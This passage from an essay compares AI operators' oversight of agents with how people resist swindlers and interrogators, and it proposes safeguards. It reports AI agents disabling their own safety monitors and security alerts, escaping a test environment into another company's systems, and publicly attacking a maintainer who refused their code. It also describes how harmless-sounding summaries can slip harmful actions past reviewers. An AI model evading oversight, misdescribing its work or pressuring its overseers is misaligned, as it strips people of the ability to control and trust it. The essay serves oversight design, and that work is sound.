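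Expert operators are therefore probably less vulnerable than the public, but mainly when they judge something they understand well. A programmer reviewing code in an unfamiliar language, for example, is closer to an online worker than to an expert.

### Liking, wording and confidence

Rapport rarely develops when someone approves commands or reads finished code, but it can in a long conversation. The best-known case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing LaMDA, a conversational language model, for hateful or discriminatory language. In 2022 he came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He told The Washington Post about his belief and published conversations with the model. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had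 made such claims.

The case shows that a professional tester can form such a belief and, if Google was right about the others, that few did. LaMDA was much weaker than the systems of 2026, and developers can now make a model's manner warmer or colder, as the month-long study of human-AI relationships did. The rapport an operator feels therefore depends partly on the developer's choices. An employer could choose a businesslike system for supervised work, though nobody has shown that this makes it easier for the operator to refuse.

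A system that describes its own work can more easily make a harmful action sound harmless. An approver can check a description like "cleaning up temporary files" only if they also see the exact command. Reviewers almost always read some of the system's own account, because they don't have time to reconstruct everything it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites research by Google DeepMind, which expects attackers to exploit this with harmless-looking summaries.

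A description can mislead even when no attacker wrote it. In the other case that OpenAI reported in October 2026, an agent was repairing a testing system when it switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated that instruction as a reason to silence the alerts. If such an agent reports that it has "followed the instruction not to send messages", an operator reading quickly may not question it.

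Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment rated how confident they were that each solution met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. This is confidence in a piece of work more than a belief that nobody could fool them, but it has a similar effect because a confident reviewer stops checking.

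Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, although their average confidence barely changed. Every participant saw results, so the improvement could have come from practice, feedback or both. Employers can arrange such feedback, whereas a bank teller may never learn which customers were lying.

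### What it costs to refuse

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, even though rejecting a command takes one keystroke and embarrasses nobody. A plan contains more to disagree with, but it also arrives before the agent has done the work, so it is easy to change. Rejecting a finished product may mean losing an afternoon's work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI.

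Sometimes the consequences of refusing an AI system come from outside the task. When the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an AI agent's code, the agent attacked him publicly and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up post that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked to its version of events. He did not give way. He could point to the project's existing rule that a human must take part in new contributions, and nobody employed him to get more code accepted.

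An operator at a company could instead have no rule to cite and a manager who wants the work finished. How hard it is to refuse therefore depends heavily on the employer. It is unknown whether operators have rehearsed refusing, because none of these studies had people practise saying no to an AI system.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several of the strongest pressures in the other fields have no counterpart in an operator's job. A suspect may confess because it seems to be the only way out of the room, and may also fear what will happen in court. An operator can leave, and has no ordeal to end by approving a bad command. The system also isn't physically present, although people obeyed Dr Smith and the hoax caller over the telephone.

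Fraudsters also choose whom to approach, whereas an AI system usually works with whichever operator the employer assigns. If one gatekeeper in 20 is highly susceptible, the system will usually get one of the other 19. For this reason alone, success rates from fraud probably overstate how often the system would succeed with operators. However, it might have some choice over when it asks, and operators are less careful late in a session.

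Other features of the job are new, and some make it harder. Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this as a main reason oversight breaks down, and warns that reviewers may start approving work by reflex long before any failure is visible. Many copies of one model also work at once, so a description that happens to mislead one operator may appear on thousands of screens the same day, whereas a con artist's trick may spread slowly to other con artists.

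Over a longer period, operators may lose the skills they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who only supervises gets little practice at the work and is least prepared for the rare events that matter most. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills rusty. The worry is plausible, but an interview can't show how fast such skills fade or how much that affects supervision.

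Operators also have an advantage over bank tellers and prison officers, because software can record every request and answer, including refusals. When a clerk hangs up on a swindler, the refusal leaves no trace. Such records let Anthropic count its users' approvals, but a record helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

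The other great advantage is that developers can retrain the influencer, whereas a bank can't change the habits of the people who try to defraud it. A successful correction could reach every copy of a model at once. But developers need to know what to correct, and OpenAI said in October that it had no satisfying explanation for what its two agents had done.

### How small risks add up

If *p* is the chance of failing once and the occasions are independent, the chance of failing at least once in *n* occasions is:

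1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who clicks on 10% of fake phishing emails and receives one a month for eight months has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of clicking at least once. In the hospital phishing trial, just over 56% of employees did so. The failures must have been spread widely, because if the same 10% of employees had clicked every time and the rest never had, only 10% would have clicked by the end. The close match with 57% is partly luck. The average failure rate was nearer 12%, which would give 64%, so some employees were probably more likely to click than others.

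Suppose an operator has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful request. Over 500 harmful requests, the chance of approving at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. An operator who sees 100 prompts a day, with one in 1,000 harmful, would take 5,000 working days, or 20 years, to see that many harmful requests. A company with 1,000 such operators would see them in five days. In a year of 250 working days, its operators would see 25,000 harmful requests and wrongly approve about 25.

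These inputs are invented, and 0.1% is very generous, since most people in Anthropic's test approved the dangerous command. Operators' failures are also unlikely to be independent when they all work with the same model. If a harmful command looks harmless to one operator, it will probably look harmless to many, so a company may have no failures for months and then several in one morning. The long-run average would be the same, but a month without failures would be weaker evidence of how safe the operators are.

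### Is persuasion the main danger?

Most of the failures that researchers have measured among operators happened without persuasion. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands that nobody had argued for. The danger was detectable, since Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. None of the three well-known AI incidents involved a system persuading a supervisor to approve something harmful either. Lemoine formed a belief about LaMDA, Shambaugh refused the agent's code, and OpenAI's two agents weakened the monitoring without asking anyone to agree.

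Inattention is probably the larger danger today for people who approve single actions, but attentive people aren't necessarily safe. The dermatologists looked at the AI's sources and still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support. About half of the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith had noticed that the dose was excessive.

The balance may also shift as software takes over routine approvals, because users then decide mainly on actions that an automated check has blocked. They are likely to be paying attention, but the explanation of the action comes from the agent that attempted it. Even a vigilant user can be wrong if the explanation is convincing and they have no other source of information. An AI system's persuasiveness therefore matters most in the few decisions that automation leaves to people, and in reviews and long conversations, where the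 operator is already reading arguments.

### Influence without intent

A swindler wants money, but it's often unclear whether an AI system is trying to influence anyone. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. ABC News reports that the company is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

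People can mislead others without meaning to. Many detectives who obtain a false confession believe that the suspect is guilty. Galanti's sense of what a weaving should cost changed during her fieldwork in a Guatemalan village, though nobody there was trying to change it. Fatigue and dependence on the system for information can likewise lead an operator to approve something harmful, whether or not the system has any aim.

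Training might produce persuasive habits without any intent to persuade. Rhoads and Cialdini pointed out that salespeople keep the methods that work. If developers train a system partly on whether people accept its proposals, they may reinforce good work, but also descriptions that make poor work sound finished.

Intent still affects how the influence develops. An influencer who wants a particular answer can try a new story when the first one fails, or wait until the operator is tired. A system that misdescribes its work by accident is more likely to repeat the same kind of mistake, which operators can learn to look for once they have seen it. The con artists and interrogators in the earlier cases adapted to each person, so their methods are a better guide to a system that pursues a goal than to one that errs by accident.

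## Which safeguards work when individual resistance fails?

Some police forces and banks now protect people under pressure by involving someone else in the decision or limiting how long the pressure can last, rather than expecting them to resist alone. An employer could make similar changes to an operator's work, though most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from police stations and banks.

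### Why rights warnings fail

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the US Supreme Court required police to warn suspects of their rights, to offset the pressure of interrogation. But about 80% or more of suspects give up their rights to silence and a lawyer. Kassin and colleagues describe several reasons, including innocent people's belief that they have nothing to fear.

One reason Miranda warnings can fail to protect suspects is that they are confusing. Researchers collected warnings from more than 600 jurisdictions and found over 900 versions, ranging from 21 to 231 words. In another study, 62% of people wrongly thought that saying "I might want a lawyer" invoked their right to one. Officers may also present the rights as a formality. In one experiment, innocent people gave up their right to silence more often when it seemed trivial. In a study of 293 warnings for young suspects, 86% of the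 waiver forms asked suspects to give up their rights, and very few asked whether they wanted to use those rights.

Clearer wording would not be enough, because innocent people tend to give up their rights even when they fully understand them. To use them, a suspect has to interrupt a police officer who wants to start asking questions. Warnings about fraud also leave people to act alone. The FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group describes a small experiment in which people received a leaflet about technical support scams and an identity card holder that carried another warning. When researchers later staged such a scam, over half of the recipients entered a number from the back of their card.

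An approval prompt has a similar weakness. It tells operators that they may refuse, but they still have to do the refusing.

### Who else is consulted

In the United Kingdom, an "appropriate adult" who is independent of the police must accompany suspects under 18 and vulnerable adults. Some American states now require young suspects to speak to a lawyer before they give up their rights, or to have one in the room. Suspects don't have to ask for these safeguards, which therefore help protect those who wrongly believe that being innocent is protection enough.

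Kassin and colleagues base their case for lawyers mainly on how badly suspects protect themselves, rather than on a comparison of interrogations with and without a lawyer. They also note that requiring parents to attend can leave young suspects worse off, because parents often don't know how to protect them. A companion therefore needs some relevant knowledge as well as good intentions.

A bank teller can be the outsider for a customer about to send money to a swindler. In 2018 AARP tested BankSafe, a course for staff at banks and credit unions, with 1,816 employees from 82 institutions, including an untrained comparison group. According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, employees learned to recognise signs that someone was exploiting an older customer and to report them to managers, social services or the police. They often delayed a suspicious payment or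 put a hold on the account. They also left a note on the customer's file to warn staff at other branches about the attempt, a warning that Ruth's colleague at the next desk doesn't have when the swindler tries again.

Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) reports that trained employees saved customers an average of $865 per employee over six months, compared with $70 for the others. The trained group saved $900,915 in total, according to AARP (2019), but $500,000 of that came from a single customer, according to Next Avenue. Without that customer, the trained employees' average would have been about $385, between five and six times the others' average instead of twelve.

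Trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected cases, a difference that a single rescue cannot explain. But some of those suspicions may have been wrong, and it is unclear from Virginia Tech's account whether the training was randomly assigned. In 70% of the cases where staff saved money, the suspected culprit was a relative. The FTC's advisory group warns against treating research on exploitation by relatives as evidence about fraud by strangers.

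Even so, the results look much better than those of the hospital's phishing training. BankSafe taught staff what to do when they were suspicious. The tellers were also not usually the people the swindler had spent weeks persuading, so they saw the request fresh, as the cook and the maintenance worker did when they walked in on the hoax call at McDonald's.

An employer could give operators the same help by letting them pause any request and ask a colleague, without counting the delay against them. For the riskiest requests, the colleague could join automatically, so nobody would need to admit to a doubt. This is still a proposal for operators, and the closest test is the small study of nurses who could consult others. Most of them refused the order, but the drug was also more familiar, which may partly explain why.

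The person they ask also has to be independent. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes chat groups in which some scammers pose as investment mentors and others as satisfied members. A victim who asks the group for a second opinion gets it from the scammers. An operator who asks another copy of the same AI model faces a milder version of this problem.

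### Where the information comes from

Police in England, Germany, Japan and several other countries may not lie to suspects about evidence. Ten American states have banned such lies since 2021, but only when the suspect is a minor. Kassin and colleagues want to extend the ban to adults, because false evidence misleads them too.

Many police forces have also changed how they question suspects. Police in the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia and New Zealand use a method called PEACE, which stands for planning and preparation, engaging and explaining, account, closure and evaluation. Interviewers build rapport, ask for a full account and then test it against the evidence, without assuming from the start that the suspect is guilty.

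Catlin and colleagues compared information-gathering interviews with accusatorial ones, such as those using the Reid technique. The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.41 times as high in the accusatorial interviews. If 10 of 100 innocent people would confess in an information-gathering interview, about 33 would confess in an accusatorial one. The comparison combined only seven studies, mostly of students, and the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.77 to 10.97.

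In these experiments, guilty people confessed somewhat less often in accusatorial interviews, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results do not support the objection that detectives need pressure to get confessions from the guilty, but experienced criminals may react differently from students who have cheated on a task.

Full video recording gives courts a record that doesn't depend on the detective's memory. In one experiment, 61 police investigators questioned men about a staged crime, and the investigators who knew about the camera used less minimization. In another, officers' written reports left out many of the tactics they had used. People who read the reports were more likely than people who read transcripts to judge innocent suspects guilty. Some police worry that suspects will stop talking on camera. Of 122 real suspects, researchers told a randomly chosen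 group that they would be filmed, and none of that group refused to continue.

A recording also helps honest interrogators discover their own mistakes. James Trainum, a retired detective, watched one of his old interrogations years after a court had exonerated the woman who confessed to him. He saw that he had unwittingly shown her evidence that she later included in her confession. But viewers, even trial judges, consider questioning less coercive when the camera shows only the suspect than when it also shows the interrogator.

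An operator's records could have the same gap. If a log shows what the operator approved but not the system's earlier messages, an investigator will probably blame the operator's carelessness and miss a misleading description from the system. Recording both takes little effort, but nobody has shown how much it would improve operators' decisions.

In payments, the equivalent of independent evidence is a call-back to the supplier. In a common fraud, an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details. Business email frauds like this cost victims in Singapore S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The police say victims usually find out when the real supplier complains about a late payment, or when they check with the supplier. The police advise staff to verify every change of bank details.

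If Ruth rings the supplier on a number already in her files, the swindler no longer controls what she learns. The call takes a few minutes and may annoy a supplier who really has changed banks. Police figures cover reported frauds, so they can't show how many clerks made this call and stopped a payment.

Operators can likewise check an agent's claim against something the agent did not write, such as the original file or a test prepared by someone else. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with automatic tests suggests that such evidence can help, but that operators may rely on it for things it doesn't check.

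### How long pressure can last

Kassin and colleagues propose that police departments limit how long they detain and question a suspect, and require a supervisor to approve any extension and renew that approval at regular intervals. This brings in someone who has not been trying to get a confession. The evidence for a limit comes from the long interrogations in known false confessions and from the experiment on lost sleep, not from a trial of the limit itself.

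Banks can also interrupt pressure by delaying a payment. The FTC's advisory group describes a field test in which researchers taught people about scammers' tactics and the value of waiting and checking before deciding. Those people were much less likely to respond to a fraudulent offer later, but we can't tell from the test how much the advice to wait contributed. A delay also does little good if the victim keeps talking to the swindler.

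Singapore allows the longest delay of this kind. Sun (2025), a minister, told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* about a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to an online boyfriend who supposedly worked on an oil rig. Her family and the police told her it was a scam, but nobody had the legal power to stop her payments. Sun also said that victims had made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024.

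Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, police can order banks to block a person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. Police must reasonably believe that the person will otherwise send money to a scammer, and must have tried persuasion first. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), an order lasts up to 30 days and police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can ask the police for access to money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

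Police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in force. Police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer at risk. The other two had run for the full 180 days, so they ended because time ran out, not because police had found the victims safe.

Twelve orders are far too few to explain why Singapore's scam losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026. The police say that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in those six months by intervening with victims. The orders are a last resort for the few people whom nobody can persuade. They do not cover cryptocurrency exchanges, money transfer firms or electronic wallets, which Sun acknowledged scammers could also use.

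The main objection is that competent adults may spend their own money as they like, even foolishly. Lim (2025), an opposition member of parliament, supported the law in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?* but called it a significant intrusion into private transactions. He also doubted that police could always recognise a scam, and asked whether a 30-day freeze might only postpone the loss. He suggested letting people opt out in advance, or name a trusted friend or relative to freeze their account instead of the police.

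Sun replied to such concerns that the orders are temporary, and that families and sometimes the state have to support victims afterwards. About 90% of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals. Respondents may not be typical of the public, and even if they are, a majority can't settle how much freedom an individual should have.

Letting people opt out of scam protections in advance would respect the choice they make when nobody is pressing them. But a scammer could coach a victim to opt out. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, proposed guarding against this with a 30-day wait, a request in person and compulsory counselling. These conditions would make the opt-out too slow for a scammer in a hurry to use, but would cause some inconvenience to others who want to opt out.

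Police can avoid much of the objection by acting against the scammer instead of the victim. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, proposed letting police order companies to disable suspected scam accounts for up to 30 days, extendable once. Victims would remain free to spend their money, but innocent customers could be locked out of their accounts.

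The objection is much weaker for Ruth or an AI operator, because they guard their employer's property. A firm that limits what one employee can approve isn't interfering with how she runs her own life. The limit does reduce her discretion and may slow down good decisions.

It is harder to say how long an operator should work without a break. The falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test is a reason to limit sessions, but a break would do little if the rate fell because of habit rather than tiredness.

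Employers could also rotate operators between systems. This would leave less time for attachment to grow and bring in people who had not made the earlier decisions. Regular staff moves at the prison might have interrupted Joyce Mitchell's relationships with the two prisoners. But a new operator knows less about the work and may rely more on the system's own summary of it. Rotation and session limits are proposals for AI supervision, and a trial would need to measure the mistakes that handovers cause.

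### Rules fixed in advance

Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, which lets customers block digital transfers from part of their savings. Lim reported that it covered 61,000 accounts holding S$5.4 billion. If a swindler later persuades a customer to send everything by phone, the locked money stays in the bank.

A written rule is weaker than a lock because people can break it, as the nurses who obeyed Dr Smith broke their hospital's rules. Rules still help people who want to refuse, as his project's rule helped Scott Shambaugh, because they can cite the rule instead of arguing about the case.

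An operator's employer could decide beforehand that no agent may delete a live database, even if someone approves it during the session. Many users of Claude Code already write rules in advance, but mostly to let commands run without asking. A ban like this needs exceptions for real emergencies, and someone outside the conversation should grant them. Otherwise an agent with a good explanation still has to persuade only the operator. The arrangement is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from these other settings.

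### Whether one person can act alone

In the earlier example, an operator who wrongly approved 0.1% of harmful requests had a 39% chance of approving at least one in 500. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer who is equally careful, and both must approve. Let *p* be each reviewer's chance of wrongly approving a harmful request when deciding independently, and let *c* be the share of cases in which the second simply follows the first. The chance that both approve it is:

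*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

If the second reviewer always decides independently, *c* is zero and the chance is one in a million. Over 500 harmful requests, the risk falls from 39% to about 0.05%. If the second reviewer follows the first reviewer half the time, the risk is about 22%, roughly the same as with one reviewer and half as many harmful requests. If the second follows one time in ten, the risk is still about 5%.

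Better training for the second reviewer would hardly help. Even if that person never made a mistake when deciding independently, the risk would still be about 22% if they copied the first reviewer's decision half the time. The company would gain far more by making the second decision independent.

Forensic science has the same problem. Kassin and colleagues describe experiments in which, after learning that a suspect had confessed, fingerprint examiners changed their earlier judgements and polygraph examiners saw more deception in ambiguous charts. A court may then treat the examiner's finding as independent support for the confession, even though the confession influenced it. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend that police not tell examiners about a confession.

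Employers could hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided. Both could still be misled by the same summary, so the second should also look at the original evidence before reading the agent's account. This arrangement is a proposal, though experiments support the reason for it.

A second approval also takes time and produces more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 operators each review 100 prompts a day, nearly all harmless, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless ones. With one reviewer per prompt, the company blocks about 1,000 good actions a day. If a second reviewer must approve everything the first approves, it blocks about 1,990, and the second reviewers have to read roughly 99,000 prompts. The first reviewers may also read less carefully if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. A company would therefore probably reserve second approval for actions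 that are hard to undo.

Software can do some of this checking with less effort. In Anthropic's test, the automated check caught most of the dangerous commands, which is the most direct evidence for any of these safeguards in an operator's job. The commands it missed matter more if the human tends to miss them too.

### What laws and companies require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it. The article will apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2028. A company's use of an agent to write its own software will usually not count as high-risk.

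When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this is disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't limit session length or require rotation or a second approver.

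Google DeepMind's own rules address persuasion more directly. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which it considers a model capable enough to pose a severe risk. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios it was tracking the capability and had developed new tests. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as "exploratory".

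Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published the following month, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A separate section on misalignment covers stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. The manipulation threshold therefore applies more naturally to a person using a model to swindle the public than to a model influencing its own operator. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several changes but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.
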